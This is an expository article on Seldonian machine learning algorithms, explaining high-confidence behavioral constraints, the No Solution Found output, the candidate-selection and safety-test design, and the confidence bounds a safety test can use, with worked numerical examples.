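# Seldonian algorithms and high-confidence safety constraints in learning

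## What does a Seldonian algorithm promise?

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine learning algorithm with a proven limit on the probability that it returns a model that behaves badly. The user defines bad behavior and sets the limit, say 5%. If the data cannot support any model with enough confidence to meet that limit, the algorithm returns no model. The guarantee covers only the kinds of bad behavior that the user has defined. Researchers have built such algorithms to predict students' grades, adjust insulin doses in simulated patients and fine-tune language models.

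### A regression that favors one group

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) motivates the idea with an invented hiring problem. An employer has records of 1,000 past applicants. Each record includes a score for résumé quality, a score for the aptitude the applicant later showed, and the applicant's group, A or B. The employer uses least squares to fit a straight line that predicts aptitude from résumé quality. Least squares picks the line with the smallest average squared error. New résumés do not state the group, so the line cannot use it.

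Thomas and colleagues measure discrimination as d, the average over-prediction for group A minus the average over-prediction for group B. A line may predict higher aptitude for one group without discriminating in this sense, since that group may really have higher aptitude. It discriminates if, on average, it over-predicts for one group and under-predicts for the other.

In the simulation, aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and résumé quality is aptitude plus random noise. Over 10,000 simulated training sets, d averaged −0.67, on a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. Because résumés are noisy, least squares predicts an aptitude of only two thirds of the résumé score. The average prediction is therefore 0.67 for group A and −0.67 for group B. This underrates A by a third of a point and overrates B by the same amount, which accounts for the value of d.

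The gap comes from the objective, because the line that minimizes squared error is not the line that makes d zero. The usual explanations do not apply, since the two groups are equally large and the records are unbiased. An infinite amount of data would give the same line, and replacing the line with a curve would not remove the gap.

The employer could allow only lines for which d is small, but which lines those are depends on how résumés and aptitudes are distributed among all applicants, and the employer has only a sample. A statistician might work it out for a line with two parameters. For a neural network that controls a robot, nobody can list the weight settings that would lead it to injure someone. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the designer of the learning algorithm, who is usually an expert in statistics, should do this job, rather than the person who applies the algorithm,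 who often isn't.

### The definition

D is the entire training data set. A learning algorithm a is a function that takes D and outputs a solution θ = a(D), which may be a classifier, a regression line or a policy (a rule for choosing actions). Θ is the set of all solutions the algorithm could output.

The user supplies a constraint function g, which assigns each solution a number. If g(θ) ≤ 0 the solution is acceptable, and if g(θ) > 0 it is not. Usually g is some measured harm minus a threshold τ, the amount of harm the user will tolerate. An employer who accepts a gap of 0.1 between the groups would set g(θ) = |d(θ)| − 0.1. The user also supplies δ, the failure probability. Together g and δ form a behavioral constraint:

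Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Four statistical terms will recur from here on.

- The *expected value* of a quantity is its average over the whole population, including people who are not in the data. The harm inside g is normally an expected value, so the user never observes g(θ) and can only estimate it.
- Data are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) if every record is a separate draw from one and the same population.
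- A *confidence bound* is a number computed from data that lies on the stated side of an unknown mean with at least a stated probability. A 95% upper bound on a harm lies at or above the true average harm for at least 95% of the data sets one might have drawn.
- The *union bound* is the rule that the probability of at least one of several errors is no greater than the sum of their probabilities.

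A Seldonian algorithm computes a confidence bound on g and returns a solution only if the bound is on the acceptable side of zero. This works even if the user does not know what the population looks like, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) lists among the method's strengths.

The designer's task is then what Thomas and colleagues call the Seldonian optimization problem:

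maximize f(a) over all algorithms a, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every constraint i = 1, …, n

Here f scores an algorithm, for instance by the expected accuracy of the models it returns. The search is over algorithms a, rather than over solutions θ as in ordinary machine learning. The designer must therefore show that the algorithm satisfies the constraints before any user supplies data, and for every g that a user is allowed to enter. Finding the best such algorithm is generally intractable, so Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies all the constraints, even if its f is far below the best possible. They call it quasi-Seldonian if the proof relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as that an average is exactly normally distributed.

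The guarantee applies to each constraint separately, with its own δ. If a user sets δ to 5% for each of two constraints, the union bound guarantees only that both hold with probability at least 90%. To get 95% for the pair, the user can halve each δ. The user can instead merge the two constraints into a single g that equals 0 if both conditions hold and 1 otherwise, as Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) suggest in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, the preprint of the same work.

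### Two probabilities that are easy to mix up

The only random quantity in the constraint is the data set D. If many users each drew a fresh data set from the same population and ran the algorithm, on average no more than a fraction δ of them would get an unacceptable model. The bound δ does not describe any one user's model, because g(θ) is fixed once the algorithm has returned a solution, even if its value is unknown.

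This matters most when the harm is itself a probability. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a neural network that classifies tumors as benign or malignant. The user wants the probability of a false negative, calling a malignant tumor benign, to be at most 0.1%. That limit is τ, and it goes inside g. Suppose the user also sets δ to 5%. The 0.1% limits how often a given classifier makes this mistake across patients, while the 5% limits how often, across training sets, the algorithm produces a classifier that exceeds the 0.1% limit.

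The two numbers cannot be combined into one overall rate of harm. In the unlucky 5% of cases, the false-negative rate could be 0.2% or 40%, because any g above zero counts as a violation and the constraint doesn't limit how large g can be. A user who wants to limit the size of a violation has to add another constraint.

Everyday phrasing blurs the distinction. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a paper on a rival method, illustrates the Seldonian approach with the constraint that "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%." A reader could take that 5% for either number. A full specification needs both, and they respond to different things. Tightening τ asks for a better model. Tightening δ asks for more evidence about the model, which in practice means more data. (The same paper notes that the guarantee covers solutions the algorithm itself returns, and does nothing to regulate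 a model that somebody else has already trained.)

A Seldonian algorithm promises safety only with high probability because a finite data set can never make an algorithm certain that it will cause no harm. If certainty were required, the developers explain on UMass Amherst's overview page, *AI Safety*, the algorithm could never act.

### Two simpler formulations that fail

Thomas and colleagues consider two more direct ways of writing the constraint than putting it on algorithms, and both are flawed.

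The obvious requirement, to find the best θ that is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, involves no randomness. A given solution is either safe or not, so the probability that it is safe is 0 or 1. The requirement therefore reduces to choosing the best safe solution, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know which solutions are safe.

The natural repair is to allow only solutions that the algorithm is at least 1 − δ confident are safe, given the data, and return the best of them. Thomas and colleagues object first that the set of allowed solutions now changes with the data, while a designer's goals should not. This objection is about elegance, and one could accept the flaw. Their second objection rules out the repair. Suppose the algorithm tests each solution separately, and each test wrongly passes an unsafe solution with probability δ. The algorithm then returns the most attractive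 solution that passed, so it fails if that solution passed by mistake. Testing many solutions creates many chances for such a mistake, so the probability of failure can exceed δ.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) had already worked through the smallest case. If an algorithm tests two policies on the same data and returns one that passes, its error rate can reach 2δ. In general, the union bound limits the failure probability only to min(1, δ|Θ|), where |Θ| is the number of solutions. With δ at 5%, twenty unsafe solutions bring that limit to 1, which makes it useless. If their tests erred independently, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Even the résumé problem has infinitely many lines to choose from.

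This is the multiple comparisons problem, familiar from medical statistics, and it explains why the probability in the Seldonian constraint refers to a(D), the solution the algorithm returns after its search. The limit of δ applies to that solution however the algorithm found it.

The guarantee applies to only one run. A user who repeats the whole procedure must again add up the error probabilities. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, gives the limit over k rounds as min(1, kδ), correcting the original paper, which had 2δ instead of kδ.

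### No Solution Found

Some requests are impossible to meet because the user has too little data for the confidence demanded or has asked for things that conflict. In the résumé problem, for example, the groups differ by 2 points in average aptitude. A line with equal average errors for both groups must therefore give them average predictions 2 points apart, so a user cannot have both equal average errors and equal average predictions.

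For such cases the framework adds another possible output, No Solution Found (NSF), and defines it as acceptable by setting g(NSF) ≤ 0. (The 2017 preprint reverses this inequality, which would make every NSF a violation. The 2019 paper states it correctly.) Without NSF, some problems would have no Seldonian algorithm.

The definition stipulates that NSF is acceptable, but this is justified only if what happens next is acceptable. Thomas and colleagues have in mind settings that already have a way of making decisions, such as the insulin doses a doctor has prescribed. The algorithm tries to improve on those doses, and if it returns NSF, the patient stays on them. The researchers concede that the formulation may not be viable where somebody must act and has no tolerable default. Even where there is a default, the definition doesn't require it to be safe. If a hospital's current practice misses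 2% of malignant tumors, it will still miss 2% after an NSF, and the run will count as a success.

Under this stipulation, an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns NSF is also Seldonian, because it never returns an unacceptable model. Thomas and colleagues call this trivial and rely on f to give such an algorithm a low score. An algorithm can therefore be Seldonian without being useful. Later work often proves a second property as well. For instance, *Beyond Prediction* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) shows that if an acceptable model exists, then under mild conditions the probability that its algorithm returns one approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

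The constraint uses δ to limit the share of all runs, including those that end in NSF, that produce an unacceptable model. The share of returned models that are unacceptable can be much higher. For example, an algorithm that returns NSF on 90% of data sets, a good model on 5% and a bad one on 5% satisfies the constraint at δ = 5%, yet half the models it returns are bad. In the impossible résumé problem above, every line the algorithm returned would be unacceptable, but it would still be Seldonian if it returned one no more than 5% of the time. The two shares are close when NSF is rare and diverge as it becomes common. So anyone who receives a model from a Seldonian algorithm should also want to know how often the algorithm returns NSF on data sets of that size.

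### Where the framework and its name came from

The work began in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies with rewards. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, computed a lower confidence bound on a new policy's average reward from records of older policies, without running the new one. Their test case was online advertising, where a bad policy costs money. The policy-improvement paper of the same year used the bound in a learning algorithm that could already return "No Solution Found," and Thomas's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), addressed the same problems. At that stage, the only undesirable behavior covered was a policy whose reward fell below a baseline. The general version, which lets the user define any g from a broad class, was submitted to *Science* in November 2016, appeared as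 a preprint in August 2017 and was published in the journal in November 2019. UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* site dates the algorithms to the *Science* paper, although the preprint already used the name. The name honors Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who forecasts the future of a galactic empire in probabilities. In Asimov's universe, the three laws of robotics are absolute commands, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human. Thomas and colleagues interpret the laws as having failed because they did not allow for probability, and think Seldon's own problem would likely have needed probabilistic constraints.

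## How does the algorithm decide whether to return a model?

Testing many models on the same data lets bad ones through by luck. The standard Seldonian design therefore tests only one model, on records that played no part in choosing it. UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial page by the framework's developers, sets out this design. (The developers add that people often mistake it for *the* Seldonian algorithm, when it is only one example.)

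The algorithm splits the data D into two parts, the candidate data D₁ and the safety data D₂. *Candidate selection* uses D₁ to choose one candidate solution, θc. The *safety test* then uses D₂ to compute an upper confidence bound on g(θc) and checks whether the bound is at most 0.

```
Input: data D; constraints g1, ..., gn with failure
       probabilities δ1, ..., δn; an objective to maximize

1. Split D into candidate data D1 and safety data D2.
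2. Candidate selection: using D1 only, choose one solution θc.
3. Safety test: for each constraint i, compute from D2 a
   number Ui that is an upper bound on gi(θc) with
   confidence 1 − δi.
4. If every Ui ≤ 0, return θc. Otherwise return NSF.
```

For step 3 the user supplies a function that turns each record into one estimate of g. A single estimate may be far off, but the estimates must be right on average. If the constraint limits a model's mean squared error, for instance, the estimate from one record is the squared error on that record minus the limit. The test averages the m estimates from the safety data and adds a margin for chance. In the tutorial the bound is

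U = average + t × (standard deviation) / √m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 10% when m is large. This formula treats the average as normally distributed, so the tutorial algorithm is only quasi-Seldonian. Other bounds drop that assumption and pay for it with a wider margin.

### Why the guarantee holds

Take a single constraint, and suppose the algorithm has already chosen θc from the candidate data. If g(θc) ≤ 0, nothing can go wrong, because θc and NSF are both acceptable outputs. If g(θc) > 0, the algorithm makes a mistake only by returning θc, which requires U ≤ 0. In that case U lies below g(θc). But U is an upper bound with confidence 1 − δ, so it lies below the true value with probability at most δ. In symbols:

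Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) = Pr(g(θc) > 0 and U ≤ 0) ≤ Pr(U < g(θc)) ≤ δ

This holds whatever the candidate data were, so it also holds on average over all possible candidate data.

In the last inequality, the proof needs θc to be independent of D₂. A confidence bound has its stated error rate when the solution is chosen without looking at the data used to compute the bound. A search with access to D₂ tends to pick a solution that happens to look good on D₂, and the bound for such a solution can be too low with probability far above δ.

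An analyst can easily lose this independence without noticing by looking at the safety data to pick input variables or set a threshold τ, because those data then influence what the algorithm tests. Having records from the same patient on both sides of the split also breaks it. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), a paper from a neighboring field, requires a three-way split. The first two parts are used to fix the predictor, the list of candidate settings, and even the user's own limits and error level, while the last part is used only for the final test.

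The proof doesn't depend on how candidate selection works. The limit of δ would hold even if the selection were a guess, the program had a bug, or the candidate data were corrupted, though corrupted data would probably lead to NSF. Errors in the safety data or in the test itself can invalidate the guarantee, so an audit of a Seldonian algorithm should start with the safety data and the test.

With several constraints, each keeps its own δ, and the algorithm needs no correction for their number, because the candidate must pass every test. If θc violates a constraint, the algorithm can return θc only if the test for that constraint wrongly passes it. The probability of returning a solution that violates any constraint is therefore at most the largest δ. Two constraints at 5% each hold jointly with probability at least 95%, whereas the union bound, which applies to Seldonian algorithms of every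 design, guarantees only 90%. Thomas and colleagues seem to have been more cautious than necessary in their regression algorithm. They turn a limit on the absolute gap |d| into two limits, one on d and one on −d, and allow each test an error probability of δ/2. By the argument above, each could have had the full δ.

### Choosing a candidate that will pass

Candidate selection contributes nothing to safety, but it largely determines whether the algorithm is useful. If it picked the most accurate solution on D₁, that solution would often fail the safety test and the algorithm would return no model. Candidate selection therefore looks for the best solution among those it predicts will pass.

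Candidate selection can predict the result of the safety test because the designer knows the test's formula and the number of safety records, though it cannot use the contents of those records. It applies the same formula with the average and standard deviation of the candidate data, D₁. But it divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of records in D₂, since that number will determine the margin in the real test.

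A prediction made this way tends to be too optimistic. The search compares many solutions on the same records, so the ones that look safest do so partly by chance, and they tend to look less safe on fresh data. UMass reports that the problem shows up when the objective and the constraints conflict, and suggests what it calls a "hack", doubling the margin when predicting the test. No theory supports the factor of 2, but safety doesn't require one because the safety test itself keeps the ordinary margin. Too small a factor leads to more NSFs, while one that is too large makes the models needlessly cautious.

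In their 2015 work on policies, Thomas and colleagues handled the same problem differently. When they had few records, the search found policies that looked excellent on the candidate data and then failed the test. They therefore kept the candidate close to the policy already in use by mixing that policy's action probabilities with those of a new one. They chose the proportions by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting on some of the candidate data and checking on the rest.

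The designer must also decide how much data to hold back for the safety test. More safety data narrow the margin, while more candidate data give a better candidate and a more reliable prediction. Thomas and colleagues used 20% of the data for candidate selection in both the 2015 and the 2019 algorithms. The tutorial uses 40%, but UMass' *Safety Test* describes that choice as arbitrary and the best split as an open question. A routine in the developers' later software, Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.hyperparam search.HyperparamSearch*, draws many artificial data sets from the real one to estimate how likely a given split is to return a solution. Any such tuning must not use the records reserved for the safety test, for the reason given above.

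### A worked example

The tutorial problem, which UMass' *Simple Problem* introduces as the "Hello World!" of the subject, is to fit a straight line to artificial data. Each input X comes from a standard normal distribution, and each output Y equals X plus standard normal noise. The objective is to make the mean squared error (MSE) as small as possible. The two constraints are that the MSE must be below 2.0 and that it must be above 1.25:

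g₁(θ) = MSE(θ) − 2.0, with δ₁ = 0.1

g₂(θ) = 1.25 − MSE(θ), with δ₂ = 0.1

Nobody would want the second constraint, g₂, in practice, but it is included to conflict with the goal of minimizing error. The best possible line is Y = X, whose MSE is 1, so ordinary least squares almost always violates g₂ once it has a reasonable amount of data. To satisfy g₂, the algorithm has to deliberately make its predictions less accurate, but only by as much as necessary.

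For a record (X, Y) and a line that predicts Ŷ, the estimate of g₁ is (Ŷ − Y)² − 2.0 and the estimate of g₂ is 1.25 − (Ŷ − Y)². UMass' *Coding Environment Setup* generates 5,000 records and uses 2,000 as candidate data and 3,000 as safety data.

UMass' *Candidate Selection* searches with Powell's method, which needs no derivatives, starting from the least-squares line. If both predicted bounds are at most 0, a line's score is its negative MSE on the candidate data. Any other line scores below −100,000, and its score falls further the more the predicted bounds exceed 0. The optimizer therefore moves first toward lines that should pass, and then toward the most accurate of them.

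The algorithm returned a line with intercept 0.584 and slope 1.056. It barely changed the slope and shifted the line upward by more than half a unit. Because the distribution is known here, the line's true MSE can be calculated exactly. The formula is 1 + intercept² + (slope − 1)², which gives 1.345, inside the permitted range.

The returned line has an MSE of 1.345, although the user would have accepted 1.25, because the algorithm adds a margin to the user's limit. Squared errors for lines like this one have a standard deviation of about 1.84. With 3,000 safety records and t = 1.28, the margin is 0.043, so a line must have an MSE of at least 1.293 on the safety data to pass. Candidate selection doubles the margin and looks for a line with an MSE of at least 1.336 on the candidate data, which is close to the returned line's 1.345.

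With the same numbers but no doubling, the search would settle on a line with an MSE of 1.293 on the candidate data, exactly what the line would then need on the safety data. A search over two parameters hardly overfits 2,000 records, but the MSE would still differ between the two datasets by chance, so the line would fail about half the time. The doubling leaves 0.043 to spare, which raises the chance of passing to 79% under a normal approximation. This is close to the return rate in the repeated trials of UMass' *Plotting*, which levels off at about 80%. In those trials, at most 0.5% of runs at any data size violated a constraint, compared with the 10% allowed.

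### Testing again after a failure

A user who gets NSF will be tempted to adjust the candidate and run the safety test again on the same data. The damage depends on what the user learned from the first test.

Suppose the user decides beforehand to stop after k attempts and learns only that a candidate failed the test. Each later candidate still depends only on the candidate data, because the user would propose the same one after any earlier failures. The probability of returning an unsafe model is therefore at most kδ, as with k runs of the whole procedure. At the tutorial's δ of 10%, five attempts raise this limit to 50%. The user can restore the original guarantee by running every test at δ/k, starting with the first attempt.

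If the user also sees the value of the bound, or the safety records themselves, even the kδ limit no longer applies, because the next candidate can be fitted to chance patterns in D₂. The user is then in effect using the safety data for candidate selection. Using fresh safety data for each attempt removes the candidate's dependence on the data used to test it and restores the kδ limit.

Testing several candidates on the same data is valid if the list of candidates is complete before anyone looks at the results. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, do this for systems that recommend medical actions from images. They build on Learn Then Test, a general method for testing many settings of a model. They fix a list of policies using one part of the data, divide the permitted error among all the tests, and can then choose any policy that passes. They note that adding candidates after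 seeing failures would require a new argument for validity.

Dividing the error level among tests can loosen the bounds considerably when data are scarce. One of Li and Yu's data sets has 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, and their system did not mistakenly send any of them to routine follow-up. With a single test at an error level of 5%, the upper bound on the rate of such mistakes would be 6.9%. Because Li and Yu had to divide the 5% among roughly 1,350 tests, their bound is 21.6%.

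### Selecting and testing on the same data

Splitting the data means that neither step can use all of it. This matters most when the effects are small compared with the noise, since the policy that looks best on one part may look poor on the other. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) propose a method that uses every record for both steps.

SNPL is designed for settings such as a company that wants to improve one outcome, called the goal, without damaging others, called guardrails. The user sets a limit on how much each guardrail may worsen relative to the current policy. SNPL guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy it returns keeps every guardrail within its limit. It returns the current policy in cases where a Seldonian algorithm would return No Solution Found (NSF).

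The method rests on *algorithmic stability*, an idea from research on data privacy. A randomized selection procedure is ε-stable if replacing any one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is small, no single record has much influence on the selection, so the selection cannot have adapted very closely to the quirks of the data. It is then safe to test the selected policies on the same data, provided the test is somewhat stricter. For n records and a permitted failure probability δ, Cho and colleagues prove that it is enough to run the test at the level

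δ′ = (δ − β) × exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/β)/2))

where β is any number between 0 and δ, chosen to make δ′ as large as possible. They set ε to γ/√n for a small constant γ, so that the correction doesn't grow with the amount of data. With γ = 0.1, the value in their experiments, a δ of 10% becomes a δ′ of about 8.1%. That is a small price for not having to split.

SNPL gets its stability from added noise. It goes through a list of policies and uses all the data to compute a confidence bound on how well each one respects the guardrails. It then adds random noise to this bound and the cutoff, and shortlists the policy if the noisy bound clears the noisy cutoff. A fixed cutoff would not be stable, because changing one record could push a policy from one side to the other with certainty. The shortlist has a maximum length, which is ten in the main experiment. Finally, SNPL computes bounds without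 noise for the shortlisted policies at the stricter level, and returns the policy with the best estimated goal among those that pass. The correction for multiple tests has to cover only the shortlist, not the thousands of policies on the original list.

The proof assumes i.i.d. records from an experiment with known treatment probabilities, each above some positive minimum. It also assumes that outcomes are bounded and that the list of policies is finite and fixed in advance. A second version of SNPL replaces the exact bounds with approximations that become accurate as the data grow, so its guarantee is also approximate.

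Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on data from a randomized trial at a large consumer technology company, using it to choose among 2,949 policies for which users should get text messages. The goal was to improve user retention. The guardrails were that retention could not decline and the cost of sending messages could rise by at most 50%. The researchers drew repeated samples from about 13,000 observations and counted how often each method returned something other than the current policy. With 12,000 records, δ at 10% and exact bounds, SNPL did so in 99.3% of runs. They compared it with three ways of splitting the data and a correction for testing all 2,949 policies, and the best of these did so in 34% of runs. SNPL never returned a policy that broke a guardrail.

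This is a large gain, but SNPL did not eliminate data splitting entirely. Most of the full data set's roughly 1.2 million observations had gone into constructing the 2,949 policies. Cho and colleagues could not reuse those observations for selection and testing, because the list of policies would then have depended on the test data. Their method starts from a finished list, whereas candidate selection in the standard design can search an infinite family of models, such as all straight lines.

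SNPL also did worse than the other methods on artificial data with clearer effects. With 2,500 policies, it returned a new one in 20% of runs, compared with 54% for the correction over all policies and 51% for a split that used a quarter of the data for selection. With 500 policies, SNPL's rate fell to 19%, while the rate for the correction over all policies rose to 63%. Cho and colleagues designed SNPL for long lists of policies and weak effects. When effects are strong, a good policy looks good on both parts of a split, and the noise that SNPL adds probably lowers the chance of returning a new policy more than splitting the data would.

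## Which confidence bound should the safety test use?

A safety test provably limits the probability of failure to δ if its upper bound falls below the true mean with probability at most δ. Many bounds meet this condition, and on the same data some are three times as large as others. A smaller bound lets more good models pass, but the smallest ones depend on assumptions that may be false.

Suppose the safety data contain 1,000 records, each scored 1 if the candidate model caused harm and 0 if it did not. If 10 records score 1, the observed harm rate is 1%. With δ at 5%, the upper bound on the true rate can range from 1.5% to 4.9%, depending on the method. If the user tolerates a rate of up to 2%, the choice of bound determines whether the algorithm returns the model.

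In the formulas below, m is the number of safety records, Z̄ is their average score and S is the standard deviation of their scores. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and a user can rescale scores that have other known limits. The *coverage* of a bound is the probability that it lies at or above the true mean. A 95% bound is valid if its coverage is at least 95% for every distribution of scores between 0 and 1.

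### Three classic bounds for scores with a known range

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives

U = Z̄ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent records and a range known in advance. In the example, the margin is 0.039 and the bound is 0.049. The margin doesn't depend on the scores, so it has to be wide enough for the worst case, in which half the scores are 0 and half are 1, giving a variance of 0.25. At a harm rate of 1%, the variance is about 0.0099, roughly 25 times smaller, so most of the margin is unnecessary.

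The largest score in the data cannot serve as the upper limit of the range, because larger scores may be possible. Some scores have no upper limit. In the UMass tutorial problem, for example, the noise is normally distributed, so a squared error can be arbitrarily large and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. A user could cap the squared errors at some value, but the constraint would then apply to the capped errors instead of the actual ones.

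Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound, from 2009, makes the same assumptions and takes account of the observed spread:

U = Z̄ + S√(2 ln(2/δ) / m) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1))

In the example, each of the two added terms is about 0.0086, and the bound is 0.027. The last term is needed because the variance has to be estimated. It shrinks quickly as m grows but is large in small samples. With δ at 5% and 51 records or fewer, this term alone is larger than the whole margin in Hoeffding's bound.

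Anderson's bound, from 1969, uses all the scores instead of only their average and spread. With probability at least 95%, for every value x at once, the true share of scores at or below x is at least the observed share minus a number β, which is about 0.0385 for 1,000 records and δ = 5%. The bound is the average of the scores after the lowest 3.85% are replaced with the highest possible score. In the example, this turns the equivalent of 38.5 harmless records into harmful ones, so the bound is (10 + 38.5)/1,000, or 0.049, almost the same as Hoeffding's.

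Anderson's bound does better on small samples of varied scores than on data made up of zeros and ones. For 50 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, Anderson's bound is about 0.66, Hoeffding's 0.67 and the empirical Bernstein bound 0.79. However, Thomas and colleagues pointed out in their 2015 work on evaluating policies that Anderson's bound requires identically distributed records, while the other two require only independent ones.

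### The exact bound for yes-or-no harms

When every score is 0 or 1, the number of harmful records follows a binomial distribution, and no inequality is needed. The exact bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the harm rate U at which k or fewer harmful records out of m would have probability δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(m, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)^(m−i) = δ

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i records out of m. For 10 harmful records in 1,000, the solution is 0.017. If the true rate were any higher, a sample of 1,000 would contain 10 or fewer harmful records less than 5% of the time.

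The bound assumes independent records with the same probability of harm, and is valid at every sample size. Its coverage is usually somewhat above 95%, because the number of harmful records must be a whole number. Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval by default. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a 97.5% bound (0.018 here), so getting the 95% bound requires a one-sided interval.

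### Newer bounds for any bounded score

Many harms are matters of degree, such as the size of a prediction error, and the binomial distribution does not describe them. Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, extend the exact approach to any score with known limits. (Thomas is also the lead author of the Seldonian framework.)

The method starts with a rule that ranks possible data sets, for instance by their average squared score. A computer draws m random numbers between 0 and 1 to stand in for the unknown shares of the population at or below each score. It finds the largest mean compatible with those shares and with any data set ranked no higher than the real one. It repeats this many times, for example 10,000, and returns the 95th percentile of these means. A strict guarantee needs a small extra allowance for simulation error.

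Phan and colleagues prove that the bound is valid for every sample size. If the rule ranks data sets by their Anderson bound, the new bound is never larger than Anderson's. If scores can only be 0 or 1 and the rule ranks by the average, the result is the exact binomial bound, so the example again gives 0.017. The drawback is computing time, because every draw requires solving an optimization problem with one unknown per record. Computing the bound for a sample of 50 takes a few seconds.

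Another family of bounds comes from betting. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, test each possible mean q with an imaginary game. For an upper bound, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every record that its score Z will be below q. Each record multiplies the gambler's capital by

1 − λ(Z − q)

where λ is the size of the bet. The gambler may set λ using earlier records but not the current one, and may never risk more than the whole capital. If the true mean is q, the game is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. The probability of ever reaching 1/δ is then at most δ. With δ at 5%, a gambler who reaches 20 units has ruled out q, and the upper bound is the largest q that survives.

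For q = 2% in the example, λ = 0.5 is a good bet to fix in advance. The capital grows by 1% with every harmless record and falls by 49% with every harmful one. After 990 harmless records and 10 harmful ones, the capital is 1.01⁹⁹⁰ × 0.51¹⁰, or about 22.6 units. This is more than 20, so the data rule out a harm rate of 2%. Setting the best fixed bet for each q in the same way gives a bound of 0.0198.

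Betting bounds don't require records to be independent or identically distributed, as long as each record has the same expected score given the ones before it. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, they were much tighter than Hoeffding's and empirical Bernstein bounds. Some versions also hold simultaneously after every record, so a user whose candidate fails the safety test could collect more safety data and continue the same sequence of bets without dividing δ among the attempts. This works only if the candidate stays the same. The user also needs to fix the order of the records beforehand, because bets that adapt to earlier records give different results in different orders, and a user could otherwise keep reshuffling until the candidate passed.

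For a fixed number of records, a gambler can do better by choosing bets with the target capital of 1/δ in mind. *STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) recalculates each bet from the number of records left and the factor by which the capital must still grow. The gambler bets aggressively when few records remain and the target is far off, and stops on reaching it. If the final capital is always either 0 or exactly 1/δ, the probability of wrongly ruling out the true mean is exactly δ, so the test uses all of the permitted error.

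In simulations on 1,000 scores of 0 or 1, the method's intervals were very close to the best possible binomial intervals, even though it did not assume only two possible scores. In the running example, it would probably give a bound close to 0.017. Voráček and Orabona also found its intervals tighter than those from the method of Phan and colleagues, even on small samples. They proved that a version without recalculation gives intervals close to the best possible width in large samples. How much recalculation improves the method is still an open theoretical question.

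### Student's t and the bootstrap

The UMass tutorial uses the Student's t bound, which adds a margin of t × S/√m to the average score. This bound doesn't require knowing the range of the scores. It assumes that the average is normally distributed, which the central limit theorem makes roughly true for large samples. In the example, t is 1.65 and the bound is 0.015.

The *bootstrap* replaces the normal distribution with resampling. It draws m records from the safety data with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and calculates their average. It repeats this thousands of times, and the simplest version of the bound is the 95th percentile of the averages, which is again 0.015 in the example. The bootstrap assumes that the sample resembles the population closely enough to stand in for it.

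| Bound | Main assumptions | 10 harmful in 1,000 | 0 harmful in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Independent records, known range | 0.049 | 0.039 |
| Anderson | i.i.d. records, known upper limit | 0.049 | 0.039 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Independent records, known range | 0.027 | 0.009 |
| Betting, fixed bets | Known range, constant expected score | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| Exact binomial | i.i.d. scores of 0 or 1 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
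| Student's t | Normally distributed average | 0.015 | 0 |
| Bootstrap | Sample resembles the population | 0.015 | 0 |

### Why approximate bounds fail on rare harms

The last column of the table shows the bounds for 1,000 records, none of them harmful. All the scores are 0, so S is 0 and the t bound has no margin. The bound is therefore 0 at every confidence level, and would be 0 even with only five records. The bootstrap fails in the same way, because resampling zeros produces only zeros. But 1,000 harmless records don't rule out harm. If the true rate of harm were 0.3%, a sample of that size would still contain no harmful records about 5% of the time, which is why the exact bound is 0.003.

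How much this matters depends on the user's limit τ. The binomial distribution gives the probability that a model whose true harm rate is just above τ passes a safety test with 1,000 records. It should be at most 5%:

| Limit τ | Passes with Student's t | Passes with the exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.3% | 20% | 5.0% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0% |

At a limit of 1%, the t bound is only slightly off. At 0.1%, the limit in the tumor example, it would pass more than a third of unsafe models of this kind because no harm happened to occur in the safety data. The exact bound never passes a model at that limit with 1,000 records, because it needs about 3,000 even when none of them are harmful (a later section covers sample sizes).

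A standard deviation of zero looks suspicious, but the t bound can also fail without such a warning sign. Suppose a policy usually causes a small harm, spread evenly between 0 and 0.002, but in one case in 1,000 causes a disaster that scores 1. The true mean harm is about 0.002, half of it due to disasters. In 37% of data sets with 1,000 records, no disaster appears. The scores in those data sets vary in an ordinary way around a mean of about 0.001, and the t bound is about 0.00103, roughly half the true mean.

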